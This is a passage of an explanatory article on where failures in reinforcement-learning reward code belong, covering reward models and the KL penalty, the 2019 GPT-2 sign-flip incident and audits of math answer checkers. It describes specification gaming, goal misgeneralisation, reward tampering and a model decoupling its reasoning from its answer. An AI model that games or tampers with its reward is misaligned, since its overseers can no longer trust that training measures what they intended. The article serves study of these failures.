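# How to classify bugs in reward code

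## How a reward is computed and where failures are located

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A computer program usually calculates the score, called the reward. If that program has a bug, training may well continue without an error message, while the system gets steadily better at earning a score that no longer measures what the developers intended. AI safety researchers tend to sort training failures by where they arise, partly because the location suggests the remedy, but bugs in reward code are hard to place in this scheme.

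*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that acts in an environment step by step and receives observations. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability, based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The *reward* is a single number that arrives with each observation, and the agent's task is to choose actions that maximize the sum or average of its rewards over time. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often comes only once, at the end of the answer.

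### From an aim to an update

A language model being trained on school mathematics might be asked a question whose answer is one half. There are seven stages between what the designers want and any change in the model.

1. The designers have an aim: they want correct solutions. The score they would give an answer, if they judged it correctly by that aim, is the *intended reward*.
2. They set something down in words or formulas, say one point if the final answer equals the reference answer and nothing otherwise. This *written specification* may cover only part of the aim, and some projects never write one.
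3. A programmer turns it into code.
4. The code reads its inputs, here the model's response and an answer key. In a robot they would be sensor readings.
5. Out comes a raw score, here 1 or 0.
6. More arithmetic follows. The program may change the sign of the score, rescale it, subtract penalties, or compare it with the scores of other answers.
7. The learning algorithm takes the resulting number and changes the model's parameters.

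The *implemented reward* is the function from behaviour to score that the running code actually computes, including any later arithmetic. The learning algorithm receives only this function's output, not the aim or the specification. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward process" for the implemented reward function, the mechanism that collects data for it and, in some systems, a route by which users update it. The term *reward channel* has much the same scope, covering everything that carries a judgement of behaviour to the learning algorithm, from inputs and parsing to computation and transmission.

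### Reward models and the KL penalty

Stage two is difficult for some aims. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, though most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built the reward from such preferences. Hired labellers read four continuations of the same text and picked the best. The researchers then made a second network, the *reward model*, by starting from the language model and giving it a new output layer that returns a number. They trained it to give the chosen text a high score r relative to the other three, by increasing the exponential of the chosen text's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

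For style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the resulting model's text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. But the human judgements were noisy. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and they agreed with the hired labellers less often. A reward model is therefore a rough estimate of the intended reward.

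Two pieces of arithmetic follow the raw score in this design. The team normalised the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text, which kept their scale consistent. They also subtracted a *KL penalty*, a term that grows as the model's text drifts from what the original model would have written:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, ρ the original model and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the response loses 0.3 points. A response that has become less likely gains a little. The average of this logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the penalty its name.

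The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model can score sensibly, and it preserves some variety. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style only and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so they describe it as part of the definition of the task. Part of what the designers wanted was therefore encoded in the stage six calculation rather than in the reward model. Algorithms also differ in where they apply the penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), the widely used PPO applies it at every token, while the newer GRPO applies it as an explicit term at the level of the prompt.

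### Verifiable rewards

Mathematics and programming allow a more direct approach. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a *verifier*, a program or sometimes another model, checks each output and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. It may compare the final answer with a key or run the model's code against a set of tests. This requires no human comparisons or reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now use this method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLVR and human feedback as complements, since automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality and subjective tasks still need people. Some recent projects have also dropped the KL penalty where the reward comes from fixed rules. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking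 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they do so because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. The paper warns that dropping the penalty is risky when the score comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

The usual learning algorithm in this setting is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In stage six, it takes a group of the model's answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely.

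Suppose one of the two right answers is "0.5", the key is "1/2", and the verifier compares them as strings. It returns 0 for "0.5". The other right answer rises to about +2.65, while "0.5" gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so the update makes a correct answer less likely.

A *false negative* is a correct output that the verifier does not reward, and a *false positive* is a wrong output that it does. Both terms depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers care about valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. They also separate random errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on a property of the output such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. One source of these errors is parsers that misjudge answers. Gupta and Joshi find others in wrong reference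 answers, weak tests or judges, and access that lets the policy alter the verifier.

### Three places where training can fail

A well-known example of a bad objective comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and trained an agent on them (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

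OpenAI's researchers chose the wrong quantity to reward, and the agent maximised it. This account involves no software fault. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the case to badly designed shaping, in which rewards for intermediate steps change which behaviour is best overall. This is an *objective failure*, meaning that what the developers told the system to pursue differs from what they wanted.

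A *channel failure* occurs when the objective is sound but the reward is corrupted on its way to the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reports the maximum reward whatever the state of the house, so a robot that maximises its readings has an incentive to stay there. In a stronger version, an intelligent agent hijacks the channel and sets its own reward to the maximum. Both are thought experiments, but Olds and Milner reported a real counterpart in 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

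In *reward tampering*, the trained system itself alters the process that computes its reward. Leike and colleagues list the parts it might reach: the human feedback, the observations that the reward model uses, the code, and the machine register that holds the number. They expect a more accurate reward model to help with a poor objective, but tampering to call for more secure software and hardware. Such differences in remedy are much of the practical reason to classify failures.

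The last place a failure can occur is the trained system. Its *learned goal*, meaning what it tends to pursue, can differ from the reward even when the reward is correct and arrives intact. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned the easier goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, and a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*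 (2022) also found that more varied coin positions made the agent robust.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on four-option mathematics questions whose right answer was always option A. Every reward was factually correct. When the options were shuffled for testing, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored about 26 percent and chose A 99 percent of the time. It scored about 67 percent when trained on shuffled options instead. In some cases the model's written reasoning reached the right number, but the model still picked A. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a numerical check found this in 19 percent of test items and a language-model judge found it in 66 percent, so the behaviour clearly occurs but its frequency is uncertain. Larger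 Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy under the same training.

The reward each agent collects helps to tell the cases apart. The racing boat and the robot in the shower both collect high rewards while doing badly by their designers' standards. The CoinRun agent collects low rewards on the altered levels, because the reward code still counts coins correctly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" for the coin case. The boundaries between categories are not always firm. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the task specification, so a coin that never moves would be a flaw in the specification. The 2017 paper on corrupted channels counts the boat race as corrupted reward. Choices like these determine whether formal definitions count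 a bug as a changed objective or a corrupted signal.

### Why a bug is hard to place

A *bug*, or implementation fault, is a place where the code departs from the written specification or from what its author intended. For example, the specification for the mathematics model might be sound, but a programmer types a stray minus sign at stage six, so right answers lose a point. The 2019 sign flip at OpenAI, after which a language model learned to write the worst text it could, was also a bug.

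Unlike the team that trained the racing boat, the designers in this example wanted the right thing and wrote it down correctly. No sensor failed, nobody interfered with the signal, and the number that the program computed reached the learning algorithm unchanged. The model learned exactly the behaviour that earned it reward, rather than some other goal.

Bugs in reward code are hard to classify partly because the code is both the most exact statement anyone has made of what the system should pursue and the mechanism that turns the designers' judgement into a number and passes it on. A scheme from DeepMind has the same ambiguity. As Analytics India Magazine reports it, the scheme distinguishes an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"). A stray minus sign in the code is part of the blueprint if the blueprint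 is the code itself, but comes after it if the blueprint is the design document.

A bug in reward code could be classified in three ways. It could count as a change to the objective, if the objective is whatever the running code tells the system to pursue. It could count as a channel failure, if the objective is what the designers meant or wrote and the code only delivers it. Or it could count as a separate kind of failure, a mismatch between code and specification that needs its own methods of detection and repair.

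## The 2019 sign flip at OpenAI

In 2019, a programming mistake made an OpenAI language model learn roughly the opposite of what its developers wanted. The model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained during the project on human preferences whose reward formula appears above. Ziegler and colleagues describe the mistake in one paragraph of their paper, and OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), uses almost the same words. On its most obvious reading, the account is not quite consistent, so working out what the bug did takes some arithmetic.

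### What happened

The task was to continue text in a positive tone. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write 24 more. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. When the training worked, the effect was mild. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them.

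The instructions also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude". In its account of the incident, OpenAI wrote of giving such text "very low ratings". This may be loose wording, since the labellers only picked the best of four, or it may refer to an earlier version of the project that used ratings from 1 to 10. Either way, the rule taught the reward model to give explicit text a low score.

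The team refactored its code, which should have left the program's behavior unchanged, but the refactor flipped the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. OpenAI found the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish.

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. A reversed score is a valid number, so it would not cause an error message. It would also not look unusual in a summary of the scores at the start of training, because the team had normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and reversing their signs changes neither.

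The labellers may have seen the model's output during the faulty run. In some of the project's runs, they kept judging new text from the model as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model on their answers 19 times. OpenAI does not say whether the faulty run worked this way, but it suggests that letting any labeller halt training could have prevented the outcome, which makes sense only if labellers were looking at the output. In the video script *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the pseudonymous Writer assumes that they were and describes a feedback loop in which the labellers' firm rejection of explicit text made the reward model better at recognising it, which, with the sign flipped, increased the reward for writing it.

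### What reversing each sign does

In simpler symbols, the reward formula from the previous section is

R = r − b log(p/q)

Here r is still the reward model's score and b is still the weight of the KL penalty. The log ratio, log(p/q), compares the text's probability under the trained model (p) with its probability under the original model (q).

Suppose b is 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used this value for one of their summarisation tasks and 0.03 for the other, and in the sentiment runs they adjusted b automatically during training. Take three invented continuations. The first is fluent and cheerful, with a score of 2, which is two standard deviations above the average for the original model's text. The second is fluent and sexually explicit, with a score of −2. Both have a log ratio of 1, so training has made them about 2.7 times as likely as before. The third is gibberish, with a score of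 −1 and a log ratio of 20.

The gibberish has a high log ratio because the original model would almost never write it. A model that does write it must have raised its probability, here by a factor of about 500 million, or about 2.3 per token over 24 tokens. Real runs can drift further. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with the same kind of reward. Two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model reached average log ratios of around 50 and 85 and produced summaries with the words run together. With their b of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet these runs still earned a higher total reward. The signs in their code were right, and they wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with these runs from an optimisation point of view.

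For the three invented texts, the reward depends on the signs as follows.

| Text | r | log(p/q) | Intended signs: r − b log(p/q) | Only r reversed: −r − b log(p/q) | Both terms reversed: −r + b log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1.9** | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Fluent and explicit | −2 | 1 | −2.1 | **1.9** | 2.1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −3 | −1 | **3** |

With the intended signs, the cheerful text gets the highest reward. If only r changes sign, the explicit text does. Gibberish then gains a point for its low score, but the penalty still subtracts two. If both terms change sign, the penalty becomes a bonus for drifting away from ordinary language, and gibberish gets the highest reward.

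The formula also helps to explain why the faulty model wrote explicit text after *any* opening. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the best possible policy under a reward of this form gives each text a probability proportional to q × e^(r/b), which shifts the original model's probabilities towards high-scoring texts. With the sign of r reversed, this becomes q × e^(−r/b). At b = 0.1, the probability of a text with a score of −2 then rises by a factor of about 500 million relative to a text with an average score of 0. Even if the original model would write explicit text after a given opening only once in a million attempts, the best policy under the reversed reward would write it almost every time.

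Ziegler and colleagues found that actual training fell significantly short of this optimum after two million continuations, the number they used in their main experiments. But the sentiment runs aimed for an average log ratio of 10. That would allow a model to write only a kind of text that the original model produces about once in 22,000 attempts, with the wording otherwise as natural as the original's.

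No such compromise exists when both terms are reversed. The reward is then highest for a model that always writes the same text, one that has a low score and that the original model would hardly ever produce. Ziegler and colleagues ran an experiment without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of product reviews to supply the score. The model wrote strings of pleasant-sounding fragments such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Reversing the penalty's sign would push a model further in this direction.

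### Which signs the bug reversed

OpenAI's account of the bug is puzzling. OpenAI says that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model wrote fluent text with negative sentiment. The natural reading is that r and the penalty each changed sign once, but that is the last column of the table, which favours gibberish. The claim that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text does not fit either, since reversing r alone leaves the penalty in place to keep the text fluent.

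Both statements make sense if "the reward" means R, the whole sum. Reversing R gives −r + b log(p/q), which does produce gibberish. Now suppose that the bug also reversed the penalty inside the sum. The program would then compute

−(r + b log(p/q)) = −r − b log(p/q)

The penalty's sign has flipped twice, so it is unchanged and only r is reversed. This is the column where the explicit text scores highest, at 1.9.

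This reconciliation is an inference. Neither the paper nor the blog post shows the faulty line of code, and the description of OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the code the team later released, does not mention the incident. One good reason to believe the reconciliation is that Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the faulty model was "still regularizing towards natural language", which would be false if the penalty had become a bonus.

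The code's terminology supports the same reading. In the released code, which Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) goes through step by step, the reward model's output is called the "score", and "rewards" are the numbers that result from combining the score with the penalty. A programmer used to these names could easily write that a bug flipped the reward and mean the combined number.

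The automatic adjustment of b provides another argument, if the faulty run used it. After each batch of text, the program compares the model's drift from the original model with a target and raises b by up to 2 percent if the drift is too large. A higher b normally pulls the model back, but with a reversed penalty it would push the model further away, which would raise b again. This would repeat for roughly 2,000 batches, and it's hard to see how the text could stay fluent.

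Writer reaches the same explanation and guesses that someone may have deleted a single minus sign in code that the program used twice, once for the penalty and once for the total. This is plausible. As Hugging Face describes it, the code calculates a log ratio for every token by subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's, and adds the reward model's score only at the last token. The two terms come from different calculations, so a sign can go wrong in several places. But OpenAI has never published the details, and more than one edit could have had the same result.

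### Where the fault lay

The sign flip was a bug in the arithmetic after the raw score, which is stage six of the seven between an aim and an update. The designers wanted cheerful text, and the labellers chose it as instructed. The reward model correctly ranked cheerful text above explicit text, but the program then reversed the ranking.

The model's behaviour is evidence that the earlier stages worked. If the reward model had learned nothing, reversing its scores would not have pushed the output in any particular direction. The output was consistently bad because the reward model had learned quite well what the labellers rejected. Two labellers judging sentiment picked the same continuation only 38 percent of the time, but the rule against explicit text was much clearer than the request for happiness. This may be why the faulty model produced explicit text rather than, say, sad stories,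 though OpenAI did not test this.

The fault is harder to classify. If the objective is whatever the code rewards, then the bug changed the objective. After the refactor, if the reconciliation is right, the program computed −r − b log(p/q), a coherent objective with its own best policy, and the model got good at it. OpenAI's description of a model that "optimized for negative sentiment" fits this view. Writer goes further and calls the case "outer misalignment", meaning that training fails to optimise for what the developers want because they specified it incorrectly. That label is harder to accept, because the instructions to the labellers and the formula in the paper both specify the task with the correct sign, and the program departed from them.

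The case for calling this a channel failure is that the reward model's scores were sound but reached the learning algorithm with their sign reversed. The repair also fits this view, because correcting the sign requires no new labels and no rethinking of what the model should do. The error is unusual for a corrupted signal, though, because a reversed score carries exactly as much information as the correct one, unlike the readings of the robot in the shower, which no longer carry any information about the house. Anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it by multiplying by −1. For a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the equivalent is to reward every wrong answer and no right one, which is the most extreme error a verifier can make.

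The KL penalty is also a problem for the channel view. The reward model produces r, so there is an original judgement to compare with what the learning algorithm receives. The penalty has no such original because it exists only as arithmetic in stage six, even though the researchers relied on it to define part of the task. If a bug had reversed only the penalty, it would be hard to identify the correct signal that the bug had corrupted, unless the formula in the paper counts as one.

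The best argument for treating this bug as a separate kind of failure is that it came from a refactor. A refactor should leave a program's results unchanged, so the old program serves as an exact specification for the new one. The team could have found the fault by running both versions on the same texts and comparing the results, without having to decide whether explicit text is bad. This would not have helped with the boat race, where the code gave points for exactly what the designers had chosen to reward. However, the cause of the reversal made no difference to what the model learned. Someone who deliberately used this reward to train GPT-2 to write explicit text would have got the same model. The behaviour, more than its origin, prompted a forum debate, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about what a flipped sign might do in a far more capable system.

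### Copying without a bug

The same project produced another unwanted behaviour, this one without a fault in the code. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each main model. The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent of the time for Reddit. The copying was selective. The Reddit model began with the first three words of the post 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "hey".

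OpenAI gives two explanations. The first is that the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries of each type and found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones accurate, compared with 6 of each for the original model. But this does not explain why labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit. They liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries. The researchers disagreed, and thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. They concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly had learned to select any summary that copied.

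In this case the reward model learned what the labellers chose, the signs were right, and training optimised the language model for the resulting reward. The problem came from the labelling instructions and the people applying them, so no correction to the code would have helped. Better labels might have helped, but in the sign-flip run they would have made the output worse, because a more accurate reward model would have rewarded the worst text more reliably. It is less clear how readily labels like these lead to copying. Hugging Face struggled to reproduce it with the released code, in a summarisation run that its team described as brittle.

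Copying also had some benefit. When the researchers trained the model on human-written summaries before training it on preferences, whole-sentence copying fell to 30 percent for news and 6 percent for Reddit, but accuracy also fell, to 20 out of 30 summaries for news and 11 out of 30 for Reddit. A designer who cared mainly about truthfulness might well have kept the model that copied more.

To the extent that copying was unwanted, OpenAI's two explanations put it in different categories. If the instructions should have discouraged copying and did not, the written specification was incomplete and the copying is an objective failure, like the boat race. If the instructions were good enough but hurried labellers took a shortcut instead of following them, the copying is a channel failure, because labellers are part of the reward channel and they corrupted a sound objective.

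## Answer parsers that misjudge answers

The sign flip at OpenAI spoiled a score that the program had calculated correctly. A program that checks mathematics answers can go wrong earlier, while calculating the raw score. Most of these checkers are rule-based, meaning they use handwritten rules rather than machine learning. The checker finds the final answer in the model's response, tidies the text, converts it into a mathematical expression, compares that with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0.

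### From a response to a 1 or a 0

The answer may come after several pages of working, so developers usually tell the model to mark it with tags or with `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box. The reward code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* checks only the text between answer tags. By default it gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer inside the tags, and 0 if there are no tags. A correct answer without tags therefore scores lower than a wrong answer inside them.

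Other extraction rules pick out the wrong text. In *Hendrycks Math extraction rule seems too strict*, fzyzcjy (2024) complained about code that takes everything between the first and last dollar signs, which LaTeX uses to mark mathematics. Given "We get $x = 3$, so the answer is $6$", this rule extracts "x = 3$, so the answer is $6", which doesn't match the correct answer, 6. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a popular open-source checker, searching for the letters A to D in answers to multiple-choice questions will often pick up a stray letter from the text. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

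Next, the checker normalises the string by removing parts that should not affect its meaning, such as spaces and units. The normaliser in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* strips newlines and trailing full stops. Without the full-stop rule, a checker that compares strings would treat `\frac{1}{2}.` and `\frac{1}{2}` as different answers. These rules can miss equivalent answers. The string checker that came with the MATH dataset ignores formatting differences in units, fractions, square roots and unnecessary LaTeX, according to AG2's *is_equiv*. It turns 0.5 into 1/2 but has no rule for 0.25, so 0.25 never matches 1/4.

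More advanced checkers parse the string into an expression, often with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so they can recognise that x + 1 equals 1 + x. Hugging Face formerly used a SymPy-based checker for its public ranking of language models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) lists answers that this checker could not parse, including "100%", a matrix and a union of two intervals. The checker also reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0.

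SymPy can also hang on difficult input, so some checkers skip expressions that might cause this. The code in cobi-inc's *Math Grader* does not evaluate expressions with more than two different letters and treats anything unevaluated as unequal, so it would reject c + b + a when the key is a + b + c. It also catches errors inside SymPy and treats the expressions as unequal.

Reward code may compare answers as strings, numbers or algebraic expressions. String comparison is the strictest, and OpenAI warns developers who use one of its graders that a model may lose reward for submitting 1 instead of 1.0. PyTorch's code compares answers with Math-Verify if that library is installed, and compares them as strings if it isn't. If the correct answer is 1/2, a response of 0.5 should therefore get a reward of 1 on a machine with the library and 0.1 on a machine without it, with the same reward code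 and no error message.

An algebraic comparison usually subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether SymPy can simplify the difference to zero. SymPy can fail to do this even when the expressions are equal. *Marking Maths, Part 2*, from the physics teaching site Isaac Physics, describes a complicated expression that equalled the expected answer, F/m, but that SymPy failed to match. SymPy had allowed the variables to be complex numbers, for which √(x²) is not always x.

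They also had the opposite complaint. The site wanted students to write F/m, and accepting any equivalent expression defeated the purpose of the question. Math-Verify deliberately rejects some equivalent answers for a similar reason. It rejects the answer 1 < x < 2 when the key is the interval (1, 2), but accepts the interval when the key is the inequality. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy the question and collect the reward.

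A slow comparison can hold up training, so developers set time limits. In inclusionAI's training code, a check that times out or crashes contributes a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The time limits can also have bugs. Math-Verify's relies on an alarm signal that works only in a program's main thread, so in April 2026 the developers of verl, a training framework, moved these checks into separate processes. verl now allows 30 seconds per check and then gives the default score of 0. A correct answer that SymPy simplifies too slowly still scores 0, because a reward of 1 or 0 can't show that the check was inconclusive.

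### An audit with rewritten answers

To count wrong rejections, someone normally has to decide which rejected answers were right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers. This technique, called metamorphic testing, changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For example, adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` doesn't change its value, so a checker that accepts the fraction alone but rejects it with the full stop has made an error, and no human marker or stronger model needs to confirm it.

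The audit, from September 2026, used 4,990 reference answers and 43 rewriting rules in 14 groups. Some rules always keep the answer's meaning, so if a checker rejects the rewritten answer, that is certainly a false negative. Others change the value, for instance by adding 1, so if a checker accepts the rewritten answer, that is certainly a false positive. The remaining rules add a box, a unit or words such as "The answer is". Whether a checker should accept these answers depends on its purpose, so Xin reported them separately.

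Xin tested four checkers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions such as 1/2. The others were a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project and a "cascade" that first compares strings, then numbers within a tolerance, and finally expressions in SymPy. The results below are for rewrites that keep the meaning. They cover only the forms that each checker is meant to handle, so the number of pairs varies.

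| Checker | Pairs of key and rewrite | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted, where a verdict was returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Xin counted crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to reject them all. This distinction matters for the cascade, which returned no verdict on 3,967 pairs, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets, but was right about every equivalent pair it judged.

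The cascade and the string normaliser fail on nearly the same answers, although Xin correctly concludes that their mechanisms are opposite, with the cascade crashing and the normaliser rejecting. On the 27,299 pairs that the cascade judged, their verdicts differed on only 0.4 percent, or about 110. The normaliser rejected about 4,080 pairs in total, including forms outside its stated scope. That leaves about 3,970 rejections among the pairs on which the cascade crashed, which is practically all of those pairs. The two checkers need different repairs, but in training code that scores a crash as 0, they would give almost identical rewards for these answers.

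In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1 percent of those in its plain-expression configuration. Xin argues that most of the problems are trivial to fix. In earlier guidance, Hugging Face had blamed LaTeX parsing for a checker that accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers.

The 93.0 percent depends on the mix of tests, however. Half of the equivalent pairs were whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The LaTeX configuration rejected these about as often as it rejected rewritten sets (37.2 and 37.5 percent), but the audit had 25 times as many whitespace pairs. Sets and intervals made up only 0.1 percent of the answers that Xin drew from existing datasets, so whitespace may well matter more in practice. Confirming this would require counting how often models write a stray newline or full stop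 inside an answer, and Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain the rewrites at equal rates.

The audit may also have called Math-Verify incorrectly. Hugging Face's documentation requires dollar signs or other mathematical delimiters around LaTeX, but Xin's examples of rejected pairs have none. If the audit passed the answers to the library without them, the missing delimiters, rather than the full stop, may have caused some of the rejections. Xin has released the code and the individual verdicts, so other researchers can check this.

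About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because some forms were rare in the datasets. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5 to 88.3 percent, and the string normaliser, at 87.8 percent, fell just behind the cascade, so the order at the top is not very informative. The gap between Math-Verify's two configurations is much larger. They gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of all equivalent pairs, although this figure includes forms that the plain-expression configuration was not designed to parse.

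### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

A numerical comparison needs some tolerance, or 0.33333 would never match 1/3. The cascade uses a *relative* tolerance of 1 in 10,000, which means that it accepts an answer a for a key k if

|a − k| ≤ 0.0001 × |k|

The permitted difference grows with the key. It is 0.1 for a key of 1,000, so the cascade rejects 1,001, but it is 1 for a key of 10,000, so the cascade accepts 10,001. If a problem asks how many ways ten objects can be ordered, the key is 3,628,800, and a checker with this rule would accept any of 724 wrong whole numbers.

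Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by exactly one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose key was 10,000 or more. The other checkers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's overall false-positive rate, 16.0 percent, depends on the share of large keys in the test and doesn't show that there is a threshold. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, which often have large answers, so this bug is likely to reward real reasoning errors.

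This may not be a bug in the sense of code that departs from its specification. Xin describes the cascade as comparing numbers with a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and the code does that. If this description is the specification, the code is correct but the specification is poor for whole numbers. If the programmer only meant to allow for rounded decimals, the code doesn't do what they intended.

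### Error rates on real model outputs

Rewritten answers show which forms a checker can handle, but not how often models produce those forms. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were marked wrong by Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. Two language models then re-marked these responses, and a response counted as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

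The most common cause of misjudged answers was ordinary language in either the answer or the key. Formatting was second, and differences in notation, such as intervals versus inequalities, were third.

The 38.5 percent is a share of the checker's rejections, not of correct answers. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all of them contained a box, the checker accepted about 774,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, which is about 10 percent of the correct ones. This rough estimate is close to a result Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. That checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

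The share of rejections that are mistaken also rises as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same. Take a checker that rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it rejects 50 correct and 500 wrong ones, so 9 percent of its rejections are mistakes. If 900 are correct, it rejects 90 correct and 100 wrong ones, and the share is 47 percent.

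Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured *recall*, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. They collected responses to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the key. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with those of two human markers. The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and its last column adds a general science dataset.

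| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
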